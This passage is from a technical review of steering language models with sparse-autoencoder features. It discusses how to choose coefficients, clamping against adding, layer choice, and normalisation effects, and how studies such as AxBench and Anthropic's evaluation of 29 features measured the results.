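Other studies choose coefficients without using the feature's maximum. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) adds unit-length directions, with coefficients chosen to suit the length of the residual stream. That length averaged about 1,577 in a Qwen model, 772 in a Gemma model and 35 in a Llama model, so a coefficient of 10 is less than 1 per cent of the average length in the Qwen model but more than a quarter of it in the Llama model. The paper also steers sets of features by summing their unit directions and applying one coefficient to the sum. The sum of two directions at right angles is 1.41 times as long as either one, so a stronger effect from the pair could come from the extra length.

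### Clamping against adding in the Eiffel Tower study

In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, Louapre (2025) compared clamping with adding while trying to reproduce the Golden Gate demonstration on an open model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. A published SAE for layer 15 of 32 had one feature clearly about the Eiffel Tower, with a maximum activation of 4.77.

Louapre first used 50 prompts to test a range of coefficients for adding the feature's direction to the model's activations. A language model graded each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it referred to the tower, whether it followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. A coefficient of 8.5, about 1.8 times the feature's maximum activation, gave the best compromise. On 400 prompts, this coefficient gave average scores of 1.03 for references to the tower, 1.35 for following instructions and 0.78 for fluency. An unsteered model instructed to mention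 the tower in every answer scored higher on all three.

Clamping the feature to 8.5 produced more references to the tower than adding at the same value did, without lowering the other scores. This is surprising because clamping to $c$ adds only $c - f$, where $f$ is the feature's current activation. Since $f$ is never negative, $c - f$ is never greater than $c$, so the extra references can't have come from a stronger intervention.

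Louapre suggests that clamping might counteract later features that suppress the concept, but did not test this. Another possibility is that clamping prevents overshooting. On a token where the feature is already near its natural maximum, adding 8.5 takes it to about 13, while clamping holds it at 8.5. In the first set of trials, coefficients above 10 made references to the tower rarer and produced strings such as "E E E E E". But if clamping prevented such collapses, it should also have improved fluency, and Louapre reports a gain only in references to the tower.

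Another possible explanation is how the clamp is coded. Some implementations measure the feature's current strength as the component of $\mathbf{x}$ along $\mathbf{d}$, without using the encoder. This component can be negative, in which case clamping moves $\mathbf{x}$ further along $\mathbf{d}$ than adding does. Louapre's article describes the clamp only in words, so it doesn't rule this out.

AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, had found the opposite on Gemma models, where adding worked better than clamping. Louapre thinks the difference may come from the model or the concept. The SAEs also differed, and the Eiffel Tower result comes from one feature, tested at one coefficient that Louapre had chosen because it suited adding. This is too little evidence to prefer one method in general.

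Clamping can work on Gemma. Jørgensen and Hansen clamped features in Gemma-2-9B and got scores close to LoRA's, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters, and well above AxBench's own results for SAEs. But they also selected and labelled their features in a new way and tuned the clamped value separately for each feature, so clamping may explain little of the improvement.

When Louapre made token selection less random and penalised tokens that the model had already used, the text became more fluent without losing references to the tower. Some of the apparent loss of fluency under steering therefore depended on the sampling settings.

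### The choice of layer

Templeton and colleagues steered at the middle layer because they expected to find abstract features there, and Louapre chose a middle layer for a similar reason. Features in early layers tend to respond to particular input words, and features in late layers tend to be active when the model is about to produce particular words. Steering a late feature may therefore show only that it promotes a few tokens, which is weak evidence for a label that describes a broad concept.

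The same coefficient produces a larger push relative to the residual stream at some layers than at others. In Llama 3.1 8B, Louapre found that the stream's length was roughly equal to the layer's number. By that rule, a push of 8.5 is longer than the stream at layer 5 but only about a third of its length at layer 25. A push at a late layer also has fewer layers left to act on it. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly they had to steer features to produce a fixed change in behaviour. In the deep layers of both models they studied, the required strength was beyond the range they had allowed. So when steering at a late layer has no effect, the push may have been too small.

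The intervention can be at a different layer from the SAE. *Where Steering Signals Come From* takes decoder vectors from an SAE at one layer and adds them at several others. This is a reasonable way to look for a useful steering vector, but it tests the direction more than the feature. The encoder was trained on activations from its own layer, so the feature's current and maximum activations have no clear meaning at another layer.

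In the Eiffel Tower study, Louapre steered eight features for the tower at once, across layers 11 to 23, but the combined score was only marginally better than with one feature. The features may have been redundant, or the search may have missed the best combination of eight coefficients.

### Prompt tokens and generated tokens

Like Templeton and colleagues, Jørgensen and Hansen steered at every token position, in both the prompt and the answer. They included the special token that marks the start of the text, while *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) leaves out the first token.

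Steering the prompt changes what information the model gets from the question. An attention head compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each earlier position. The better the match, the more weight the head gives to that position's value vector, which carries the information. Keys and values both depend on the residual stream, so steering a prompt token changes how much attention it gets and what information it passes on throughout the answer. If the experimenter steers only generated tokens, the model processes the question as usual.

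*One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) examines when steering can imitate a longer prompt. It proves that, for a given query, some displacement of the last prompt token produces exactly the attention output that extra words in the prompt would have produced. The match extends to later tokens only if any differences between their queries and the first lie in directions that don't affect the comparison between the relevant keys. Steering more tokens can add further conditions of this kind. The theorem applies to a displacement chosen to produce this match, and a feature's decoder direction will not usually do so.

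The same push can also be larger relative to the stream's length in the answer than in the prompt. In the Qwen model from *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, the stream's average length was 1,577 over the prompt and about 840 over the answer, so a push of 1,000 was 63 per cent of the average in the prompt and 119 per cent in the answer.

Some recent methods steer only some of the tokens in an answer. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) applies a fixed SAE direction at a random subset of positions. If each token has a one-half chance of being steered, the total push is on average half that of constant steering at the same coefficient, and a fair comparison has to allow for this. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) studies rules for choosing which tokens to steer. It builds its direction from several features that are more active on text showing the target behaviour than on neutral text.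 If such a method succeeds, the result is evidence about the rule and the set of features together, but little evidence about any one of them.

### Constant and fading pushes

Steering a feature with the same strength at every token can make a model repeat a single word. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, steered a feature in Gemma-2-2B that was active on worked mathematical solutions. With a constant coefficient of 600, the model wrote "Since Since Since" and its accuracy collapsed. A coefficient of 200 preserved some accuracy. The repetition is probably because the feature promotes "Since" as an opening word, and constant steering promotes it just as strongly at the second and third tokens.

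Xie's remedy was to let the push fade as the answer grows:

$$\alpha_t = \alpha\left(\frac{1}{1 + \omega t}\right)^k.$$

Here $t$ is the number of tokens generated so far, $\alpha$ is the starting coefficient, and $\omega$ and $k$ control how quickly it falls. With Xie's values of $\alpha = 400$ and $\omega = 0.5$, and with $k = 3$, the coefficient is 400 at the first token, 119 at the second, 50 at the third and 3.2 at the ninth. Accuracy was lower when $k$ was 1 or 2, which makes the coefficient fall more slowly, than when it was 3 or 4.

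Xie's method typically also shrinks the steered vector back to the stream's original length. If the stream has length 20 and the push has length 15, at right angles to it, their sum has length 25. Scaling that back to 20 leaves 16 of the original stream and 12 of the feature. Rescaling therefore weakens everything else in the stream by a fifth, which adding alone would not do. If the push is many times longer than the stream, the rescaled vector points almost entirely in the feature's direction. That could cause repetition too, since the later layers would receive nearly the same vector at every steered token.

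Steering with a constant coefficient can work well for a property that has to last through the whole answer. Xie steered the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B with a constant coefficient of 200, without asking for lowercase. One feature raised the share of answers entirely in lowercase from zero to 92 per cent. The steering worked, but it didn't support the feature's published label, which was about punctuation in conversation.

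For the mathematics feature, the first word may account for nearly all of the benefit. Gemma-2-2B solved 5.8 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems without help, 16.8 per cent with the fading steering, and 16.4 per cent when Xie supplied the word "Since" instead of steering. Xie concludes that steering this feature works much like adding a guiding word to the prompt. Steering that has almost vanished by the ninth token can test whether a feature starts the model on a worked solution, but it is a poor test of whether the model uses that feature while working through the solution.

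## How far to amplify

Xie's mathematics feature and the Eiffel Tower feature each worked only within a limited range of coefficients. A steering result therefore depends on the coefficient the experimenter chooses, and many experimenters set it to a multiple of the feature's maximum activation.

### The maximum activation as a unit

Features differ in scale. If one feature reaches 3 on its strongest text and another reaches 60, a push of 20 is far above the natural range of the first but well within that of the second. Expressing the push as a multiple of each feature's maximum removes this difference. This takes little extra work, because researchers already collect a feature's strongest examples to label it. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compares how interpretable SAEs are with how well they steer. It multiplies a feature's direction by a steering factor and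 a scale, and gives the maximum activation as an example of the scale.

However, a maximum is unstable because it grows with the amount of text sampled. Suppose that a feature's nonzero activations follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. The largest of $n$ activations is then about $\ln n + 0.58$ on average, which is 7.5 for 1,000 active tokens and 14.4 for a million. "Five times the maximum" would mean a push of 37 with the smaller sample and 72 with the larger one, although the feature is the same. Real activations may have a longer or shorter tail, but adding text never lowers the maximum, and one unusual document can raise it a lot.

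The maximum also depends on what the text is about. Templeton and colleagues measured it on the SAE's training text, while Guo and colleagues measured it on their short test prompts. A feature for Arabic script might barely activate on prompts about capitals and sums, so five times its maximum there could be less than its ordinary strength on an Arabic newspaper.

The maximum also doesn't indicate how large the added vector is compared with the residual stream. Before training their SAEs, Templeton and colleagues rescaled the model's activations so that their average squared length equalled the number of dimensions, $D$. A typical activation vector then has a length of about $\sqrt{D}$. Steering a feature with a maximum of 8 at level 10 would add a vector of length 80. This would be longer than a typical activation vector if $D$ were 4,096 (length 64), but much shorter if $D$ were 16,384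 (length 128). Templeton and colleagues do not disclose the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, so readers cannot tell which case is closer to the truth.

### What a long push does to everything else

If a stream vector has length 100 and a feature at right angles to it has a maximum activation of 10, adding the feature at level $\gamma$ gives a vector of length $\sqrt{100^2 + (10\gamma)^2}$. The cosine of the angle between the new vector and the old one is 100 divided by that length.

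| Level | Length of push | Length of new vector | Cosine with original | Feature's share after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100.5 | 0.995 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 50 | 111.8 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 100 | 141.4 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 200 | 223.6 | 0.45 | 0.89 |

The cosine matters because most current transformers normalise the stream, rescaling a copy of it to a standard length before each attention or MLP layer. Lengthening the vector in one direction therefore shrinks its components in all the others. For a push at right angles to the original vector, the shrinkage factor equals the cosine. At level 5, the next layer receives everything else in the stream, including the topic and the user's question, at 89 per cent of its usual strength. At level 10, it receives 71 per cent.

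Any vector of the same length at right angles to the stream would cause the same shrinkage, whatever concept it represented. So if a model steered at level 10 stops following instructions, the concept may not be the cause.

The last column shows how much of the normalised vector lies along the feature, where 1 means all of it. Doubling the level from 10 to 20 raises that share by only a quarter, from 0.71 to 0.89, but cuts the rest of the stream by more than a third. Once the added vector is about as long as the stream vector, further amplification works mostly by removing other information.

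In practice, a feature's direction is rarely at an exact right angle to the stream, and later layers add their own outputs, which dilute the added vector. The calculation still shows that the level alone doesn't determine how much steering disturbs the stream. A second feature with a maximum of 40, steered at level 5 in the same stream, would add a vector of length 200 and lower the cosine to 0.45. Comparing the two features at five times their maximums would therefore mean comparing a moderate disturbance with a severe one.

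### Why a correct label can fail at a high level

Stronger steering can make a word related to the concept less likely even without normalisation. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) prove this for a simplified language model that represents each context as a vector and converts it into word scores with a single matrix. They treat a concept as a set of words, and their steering vector is the average vector for contexts with the concept minus the average for contexts without it. They also assume the model has perfectly learned the probabilities in its training data.

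Under these assumptions, steering with strength $\alpha$ changes the probability of each word $z$ in a simple way:

$$p_\alpha(z) \propto p_0(z)\, e^{\alpha M(z)}.$$

Here $p_0(z)$ is the probability without steering. $M(z)$ is the word's average log-probability in contexts with the concept minus its average in contexts without it, so it is high for words that go with the concept. Differentiating gives

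$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\log p_\alpha(z) = M(z) - \overline{M}_\alpha,$$

where $\overline{M}_\alpha$ is the average of $M$ over all words, weighted by their current probabilities. A word gains probability as long as its own $M$ is above this average. But steering moves probability towards words with high $M$, which raises the average, and sooner or later the average overtakes all but the highest-scoring words.

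Suppose a vocabulary has three words: "bridge" with $M = 2$, "fog" with $M = 1$ and "the" with $M = 0$. Their starting probabilities are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.90. These become 0.26, 0.32 and 0.43 at $\alpha = 2$, and 0.84, 0.14 and 0.03 at $\alpha = 4$. "Fog" peaks at about $\alpha = 2.25$ and then declines because "bridge" is taking probability from it.

In the theorem, almost every word has a single peak of this kind. The exceptions are the words with the highest $M$, which keep rising, and those with the lowest, which keep falling. Words outside the target concept peak at lower strengths than words inside it, so there can be a range of strengths where the concept's words are still rising while the others are already falling. Taimeskhanov and colleagues report that experiments on eleven language models support their predictions.

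The theory simplifies a great deal. Few abstract concepts correspond to a fixed list of words, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge, and an SAE's decoder direction is not a difference of averages. But the mechanism requires only that words compete for a fixed total probability, as they do in every language model. An experimenter who counted mentions of fog would find good support for a San Francisco label at one strength and much less at double that strength. A weak effect at a single strength could mean that the label is wrong, or that the amplification was too weak or too strong. The strength at which the effect peaks also varies between prompts, so an average over prompts at one strength mixes cases below and above the peak.

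### Anthropic's study of 29 features

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024) tested how steering at different strengths affects a model's abilities. Esin Durmus and colleagues took 29 features from the 34-million-feature SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet, most of them related to social bias or political views, with labels such as "gender bias awareness" and "pro-life, anti-abortion". They steered each feature with factors between −20 and 20, a range they call arbitrary, and tested the steered model on MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and PubMedQA, which has questions about biomedical research.

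For all 29 features, accuracy on MMLU was highest between −5 and 5 and dropped sharply beyond that. The range was similar on PubMedQA. The *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus, 2024) shows how steering changed the model's completion of a sentence about asking a nurse a question. Unsteered, the model offered several endings, some with "she" and some with "he". With the gender bias feature at 5, it wrote "she" and added a comment on the history of nursing as a female profession. At 12, it wrote about the shortage of men in elementary teaching instead of the nurse. That answer is still plainly about gender, so it supports the label, but the model is no longer doing the task.

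Anthropic measured bias within the range from −5 to 5 using BBQ, a set of questions that covers nine kinds of social bias. Raising the gender bias feature from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10 per cent and the age bias score by 13 per cent, although the feature's label has no apparent connection with age. The direction of the gender effect was also not obvious from the label, because a feature that is active on discussions of gender bias could have made the model more careful or more biased.

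Steering some features reduced bias. Steering a multiple-perspectives feature at a strength of 5 lowered the overall bias score by about 3 per cent, the age score by 17 per cent and the disability score by 7 per cent. Steering a neutrality feature lowered the scores for all nine kinds of bias, but also reduced accuracy on BBQ somewhat.

The political features had larger effects. On multiple-choice questions about abortion, raising the pro-life feature from −5 to 5 increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 per cent, and raising a feature for left-wing ideologies decreased it by 47 per cent. Both results fit the features' labels. On questions about immigration, the pro-life feature raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 per cent, while a feature for immigrants taking jobs from native workers changed it by only 3.9 per cent. (Anthropic reports these changes as percentages,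 but where it also gives the starting and final values, they are percentage points.)

Ordinary prompts produced something similar to the pro-life result, so that result may not be a failure of the label. When Durmus instructed the model to hold various views on abortion, its share of anti-immigration answers ranged from 16 to 51 per cent. Opinions on the two subjects go together in much political writing, so the feature may have acted on an association that the model already had. Even without steering, a stronger instruction can have a weaker effect. An instruction to be generally against abortion produced 83 per cent anti-abortion answers, and an instruction to be strongly against it produced 68 per cent. With five prompts per subject, however, differences in wording could explain such a gap.

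Anthropic does not define one unit of the steering factor, so the limit of 5 may not be comparable with the bridge demonstration at 10 times the maximum activation. The unit is probably the maximum activation. The October study describes steering as adding a constant in the feature's direction and refers to *Scaling Monosemanticity* for the details, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* gives strengths as multiples of the maximum. The comparison of SAEs mentioned earlier also cites the October study for its formula, with the maximum as one possible scale. If so, the bridge demonstration was at twice the strength at which capabilities began to suffer, and the addition demonstration, at 5, was at that limit.

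Anthropic found it surprising that all 29 features had the same working range. A possible reason is that the shrinkage of the rest of the stream depends on the length of a push, not on what it represents, and is the same at −5 and 5 if the push is at right angles to the stream. If the features had similar maximum activations, and if the steering factor is a multiple of that maximum, capabilities would suffer at about the same factor for all of them. Testing this would require the lengths of the pushes and of the stream, which Anthropic does not give. The ranges may also match less closely than they appear to, since the capability curves have only nine factors between −20 and 20, and the accuracy estimates are noisy because Anthropic drew only ten answers per question.

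### From one maximum to five

Guo and colleagues examined the same transition more closely in smaller models. In the steering tests described earlier, they also added pushes of one, two and five times a feature's maximum at the last token of the prompt, in both the positive and negative directions. They calculated this maximum by multiplying the feature's largest activation on their evaluation prompts by the length of its decoder vector.

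A push as large as a feature's strongest natural activation (one maximum) usually left the answer unchanged, at least when it affected only one token. At this strength, steering a feature chosen with FDFI changed the model's top choice for the first token of the answer in 22 per cent of cases in GPT-2, 8 per cent in Gemma-2-2B, 5 per cent in Gemma-2-9B and 10 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. At five maxima, the figure was between 30 and 68 per cent, depending on the model. Features chosen for their large probe coefficients changed fewer answers, 2 to 7 per cent at one maximum and 15 to 34 per cent at five.

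The gradient forecast became less accurate over the same range. Guo and colleagues counted it as failing when the measured effect per unit of push differed from the attribution by more than half of the attribution's size. For the FDFI features, this happened in 4 to 24 per cent of cases at one maximum and in 65 to 74 per cent at five. They call such a failure "breakdown", but the term does not refer to incoherent text. They measured the log-probability of a fixed answer, which can stop changing linearly with the push while the model still writes coherently.

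Because of the bend, the size of the push can change which feature ranks first by steering effect. For each of 28 combinations of model and task, Guo and colleagues found the candidate feature with the largest measured response per unit of push and checked whether the attribution also ranked it first. It did in all 28 with a push of one standard deviation, in 16 at one maximum, in 10 at two maxima and in 5 at five maxima, where random choice would be right about 3 times. Attribution measures sensitivity near the model's natural activations, and the features that matter most there are mostly not the ones with the largest response per unit of push at five maxima. Part of the decline comes from dividing by the size of the push, which differs between features. When features were ranked by total effect, the attribution was right 18 times at one maximum and 10 times at five, a smaller decline.

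By this measure, even one maximum is a large step. The attribution worked about as well with a push of ten standard deviations, identifying the right feature 17 times. Those standard deviations come from groups of prompts with the same task, answer and length, which vary much less than ordinary texts do. Still, the comparison is a reason not to treat level 1 as a gentle setting.

### One direction with four effects

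*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) presents a single steering vector that makes a language model perform four different tasks, depending only on the vector's length. At each of the four lengths, the vector steers for one task, such as giving responses with negative sentiment, and not for the other three. This challenges the expectation that if a direction stands for a concept, a longer push along it will produce more of that concept.

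In Hewitt's second experiment, two vectors each steer the model toward a different task, but their sum steers it toward an unrelated third task. The results of the two experiments contradict two principles from a July 2024 note by Chris Olah at Anthropic. Olah wrote that a feature's intensity corresponds to the length of its vector, and that the combination of two features corresponds to the sum of their vectors.

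The first result is the more troubling one for SAE steering, because most demonstrations use levels well above 1 to draw conclusions about what a feature does at ordinary strength. If a direction can have one effect at length 10 and another at length 50, those conclusions may not hold. The effect of a disclaimer feature discussed under "Baselines and controls" also changes with the coefficient, so the concern extends beyond vectors made to behave this way.

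The obvious objection is that Hewitt's vectors are unnatural. Hewitt used gradient descent to search for vectors that produced the wanted responses, with a penalty based on the change in the model's output distribution. In a space of thousands of dimensions, such a search may find vectors unlike any activations the model produces. A decoder direction comes from a procedure that summarises activations the model did produce, without considering the steered behaviour.

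Hewitt anticipates this objection but sees no reason to regard SAE vectors, or differences between average activations, as more natural than optimised vectors. The average of many activations in a high-dimensional space is also a strange object, and optimised vectors steer better while damaging output quality less. Hewitt argues that anyone who thinks naturalness is what matters should define it formally and show that the definition excludes the counterexamples. Hewitt grants that such a definition may exist, and that some directions may behave linearly.

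The point about steering quality is weak here, because good control does not show that a vector represents anything. The demand for a definition is a stronger objection. Unlike Hewitt's vectors, SAE features come with a record of how strongly they activate on real text, so one could call a push natural if it keeps the feature within that range. But only experiments at level 1 or below would meet this definition. A bridge feature clamped to 10 times its maximum is also outside its recorded range, and the model may not treat the longer vector as a stronger version of the same feature, even though its direction came from an SAE.

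Hewitt's experiments show that such directions exist in common language models, but not how many SAE features behave this way. The bridge feature probably does not, since even at 10 its effect still related to the bridge. Finding out whether a less distinctive feature does requires testing it at several levels.

### Curves instead of single levels

A dose-response curve shows the effect of steering at many levels, from negative values through zero to the point where the output collapses. Plotting the model's general ability alongside it can distinguish cases that look identical at a single level. An effect that begins while general ability is intact and grows steadily is good evidence for the feature's label, but an effect that appears only as general ability collapses may be a symptom of damage. If the effect changes in kind along the way, as in Hewitt's experiment, the label can hold for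 at most part of the range.

A curve can support a label without rising all the way, since the theory predicts a peak for most words. Curves for two features can be compared only if their horizontal axes use the same unit. Each added level also requires another run of the test for every feature. Nine levels for 29 features already required 261 steered versions of the test, which is probably one reason Anthropic settled for ten answers per question.

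When scores are noisy, the best of nine amplification levels will look better than it is, so the experimenter should choose the level on one set of prompts and measure its effect on another.

### Strengths relative to the stream

The simplest alternative unit is the length of the residual stream. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which studies why some models become broadly harmful after training on a narrow kind of bad example, uses a version of this unit. It gives steering strengths as fractions of the typical scale of activations at the SAE's layer, measured on a public set of instructions. The researchers first steered 1,000 features at a strength of 0.4, which in their experience was a good compromise between interesting behaviour and coherent text. They then took the 40 features that had most strongly produced the behaviour under study and tried strengths from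 0.05 to 0.75. For each feature, they reported the score at the highest strength that left no more than 10 per cent of the output incoherent.

If the typical scale is the stream's length and the feature is at right angles to the stream, a strength of 0.4 gives a cosine of 0.93 between the original and steered streams, and a strength of 0.75 gives 0.80. This unit shows directly how much the push disturbs the rest of the stream, which a multiple of the feature's maximum activation does not. It also makes strengths comparable across all features in the first pass.

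However, adding the same length can push some features beyond their natural range while others stay within it. In a stream of length 100, a strength of 0.4 adds 40 to any feature. That is the top of the natural range for a feature with a maximum of 40, but four times the maximum for one that only reaches 10. In the second pass, the strength also differs between features. Using the highest coherent strength gives each feature its best chance to show an effect, which suits a search for features that can control a behaviour. It is less suitable for comparing their importance, since a feature may score higher merely because it can be amplified more before the output becomes incoherent.

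### Strengths with an equal effect on the output

Two pushes of the same length can change the output by very different amounts if later layers respond strongly to one direction and hardly at all to the other. Gonçalo Paulo and colleagues therefore match interventions by how much they change the model's output distribution. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D = \sum_z p(z)\,\log\frac{p(z)}{q(z)},$$

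where $p$ gives the probabilities of the next token without steering and $q$ gives them with steering. It is zero if the two are identical. The experimenter fixes a target for $D$ and adjusts the strength of each feature until it reaches the target.

In the example with "bridge", "fog" and "the", the divergence is 0.09 at $\alpha = 1$, 0.53 at 2, 3.1 at 4 and 4.9 at 5. It grows slowly at first and then almost linearly. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) found a nearly linear relationship in a real model, in experiments that ablated one group of features while amplifying another. In 8 of 10 cases, a straight line accounted for over 93 per cent of the variation in the divergence as the multiplier went from 5 to 20. This is weak evidence of linearity because each fit used only three multipliers.

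The slopes are more informative because they differed by a factor of five between cases. If two lines start from zero and one is five times as steep, a multiplier of 5 in the steeper case changes the output as much as a multiplier of 25 in the other, so using the same multiplier for both would make the comparison very uneven. Some of the difference in slope arose because the interventions ablated different numbers of features, so the slopes for single features may vary less.

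The same experiments show that the size of a change is weak evidence of whether it is the right change. All seven successful interventions had a divergence below 12, but so did twelve that were scored as failures. Three of those twelve had produced a correct answer that the scoring missed. A limit of 12 also allows very large changes. With natural logarithms, a divergence of 12 means that the tokens the model would normally have chosen have become about 160,000 times less likely, on a geometric average.

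Matching the divergence suits a test of labels because it separates the kind of change a feature causes from the size of that change. For the same reason, it cannot show that a feature has a strong influence. A direction that has almost no effect on later layers will need an enormous push to reach the target, and the shrinkage of everything else may then produce most of the change. Experimenters who match features this way should therefore also report the length of each push. A target based on next-token divergence may also miss differences that build up over a long answer.

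### Staying within the natural range

The most cautious choice is to keep the feature at strengths it reaches on real text. A high percentile is a better upper limit than the maximum, which tends to rise as more text is sampled. For the exponential distribution used earlier, the 99th percentile of the active tokens is about 4.6 whether the sample has a thousand tokens or a million. More text makes this estimate more precise, although the percentile still depends on the kind of text.

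Staying near the top of the range also has an advantage, because Templeton and colleagues found that labels fit strong activations best. They expect very weak activations to mean little. At half of a typical activation, a steering test might amplify something the label doesn't describe.

Setting a feature to a strength it reaches in ordinary text can still produce an activation vector that ordinary text would not. For example, clamping the bridge feature to its 99th percentile at every token of a physics question creates such a combination. Anthropic suspects that adding vectors can create states that are "ungrammatical" for the model, and suggests changing one feature only when another is active. That would keep the intervention closer to situations in which the feature normally occurs, but the experimenter would have to know which second feature to condition on.

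Effects within the natural range are often small. In Gemma-2-9B, adding a feature at its maximum activation at the last token changed only one answer in twenty, so an experimenter who only read the steered text would usually see no change. Using higher levels to make an effect visible is legitimate if the same kind of effect occurs at lower levels. With the bridge feature, the model claimed to be the bridge at 10 times the maximum. If the probability of bridge-related words also rose at the maximum itself, the claim would be an exaggerated version of something the feature does at strengths the model reaches unaided. Otherwise, it would be evidence only about a vector ten times longer than any the feature contributes on the SAE's training text.

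## Measuring the change in the model's output

Researchers can measure the effect of steering close to the intervention, as a change in the probability of a single token, or further from it, as a change in the share of exam questions the model gets right. Token probability is sensitive to small effects but provides little information about behaviour. Measures such as exam accuracy are useful because they track behaviour that people care about, although many things besides the feature's proposed function can change them.

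### The probability of an answer

The most direct measure in common use is the log-probability of a chosen answer, which Guo and colleagues used for their tasks on capitals and antonyms. It takes one run of the model per prompt and can detect the effect of an intervention too weak to change what the model writes.

A change in an answer's log-probability shows only that the answer became more or less likely. Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" at a probability of 0.6 and "Lyon" at 0.1. Under steering these fall to 0.3 and 0.05, and the lost probability goes to words such as "a" and "the". The log-probability of "Paris" has dropped by 0.69, as it might if steering had damaged the model's knowledge of capitals. But "Paris" is still six times as likely as "Lyon", so the model has probably just become more inclined to start its answer another way. A rise can also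 mislead, since a feature that promotes every city name will raise "Paris" without helping the model choose between cities. In both cases, the ratio between the probabilities of the right answer and a plausible wrong one is a better measure than the probability of the right answer alone.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, used a token-probability measure that needs no right answer. Like Gur-Arieh and colleagues, they used the model's weights to list the tokens that a feature's decoder direction most directly promotes, in this case the top 20. They then amplified the feature strongly on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and looked up the listed token that the model ranked highest. If that token has rank $r$ in a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens and probability $p$, they calculate

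$$\left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p,$$

and the feature's output score is this value with steering minus the value without.

A high output score shows that the direction promotes the tokens one would expect from its weights. For a late-layer feature, this is weak evidence for a broad label. In the two Gemma-2 models that Arad and colleagues tested, typical scores were near zero in the first half of the layers and high in the last third. An early-layer feature with a low score may still affect the output, since later layers may convert it into words other than the expected tokens.

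### Mentions of the concept

Counting how often particular tokens appear measures the effect of steering over a passage rather than on a single token. Arad and colleagues had the model continue 50 short openings by up to 20 tokens and counted how often any of a feature's 20 listed tokens appeared. An increase shows that steering made those tokens more frequent, but the feature may not represent their meaning.

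One of Arad and colleagues' features, in layer 8, was active on the word "primary". With moderate amplification, the model continued "She saw a" with a sentence about a teacher. With strong amplification, it repeated the word "school". A count of education words would have supported an education label at both strengths. Their simpler explanation is that the model wrote as if the previous word had been "primary". On this reading, the feature detects a word, and the later layers produce what usually follows it. Another feature, whose listed tokens were nearly all forms of "contact", made the model write about "lenses".

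A feature in layer 22 promoted the token "hair" directly. At its best strength, the model described a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess, and at a high strength it wrote nothing but "hair". The count of "hair" goes up in both cases. To distinguish a feature that represents the concept from one that only promotes the token, an experimenter can count related words that the direction doesn't promote directly, such as "comb" or "barber", or prompt the model in another language. The Golden Gate Bridge feature does well on this kind of test, because the steered model mentioned tolls and fog as well as the bridge.

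### Judge ratings and AxBench

A judge model, a language model that grades text, can recognise a concept that the text never names. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the standard benchmark that uses a judge model, and it compares SAE features with other ways of getting a model to write about a given concept.

AxBench took its concepts from Neuronpedia, a public database of SAE features with labels written mostly by language models. It sampled 500 labels for each of four SAEs, at layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B. It steered the instruction-tuned versions of both models, although the SAEs for the smaller one were trained on its base version. The labels ranged from "References to rental services and associated equipment" to "Statements about the nature and condition of entities". For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 answers that contained it, so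 that supervised methods could learn a direction by comparing these with 72 ordinary answers.

Wu and colleagues steered the model by adding the direction to the residual stream, multiplied by a steering factor and by the maximum activation. For SAE features, they took the maximum from Neuronpedia. They tried 14 factors between 0.2 and 5 on ten instructions per concept, such as a request to explain natural selection, and generated up to 128 tokens each time. For every method and concept, they picked the factor with the best average score on five of the instructions and reported the average score on the other five. One answer can therefore change a concept's score by up to 0.4 on the benchmark's scale of 0 to 2, though averages over 500 concepts vary much less. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* uses the same split but averages the results into one score for a whole SAE.

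GPT-4o-mini rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 on each of three qualities: whether the answer incorporated the concept, whether it related to the instruction, and whether it was fluent. Wu and colleagues used a separate prompt for each rating because a judge asked for one overall rating usually overlooked a missing concept if the answer followed the instruction. They included fluency because a model could otherwise score well with disconnected words about the concept and the instruction. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings $c$, $i$ and $f$:

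$$S = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f},$$

which is zero if any rating is zero. In one example, they steered a feature labelled "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences" at a factor of 4. Asked about natural selection, the model called it "a resounding success" and reported on it as though it were a well-attended event. The judge gave 1 for the concept, 1 for the instruction and 2 for fluency, which makes 1.2 overall.

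The table gives averages over the four SAE sites. Detection is a separate test of how well each method recognises text containing the concept. The score is the chance that a text with the concept gets a higher reading than one without it, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Method | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
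| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the given label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The SAE features steered poorly. If every successful answer had scored 1.2, only about one in seven answers would have succeeded. The last two rows also show, on a large scale, the earlier finding that activation data are a bad guide to interventions. Choosing the SAE feature that best detected the concept raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering, and the linear probe was among the best detectors but also among the worst steering methods.

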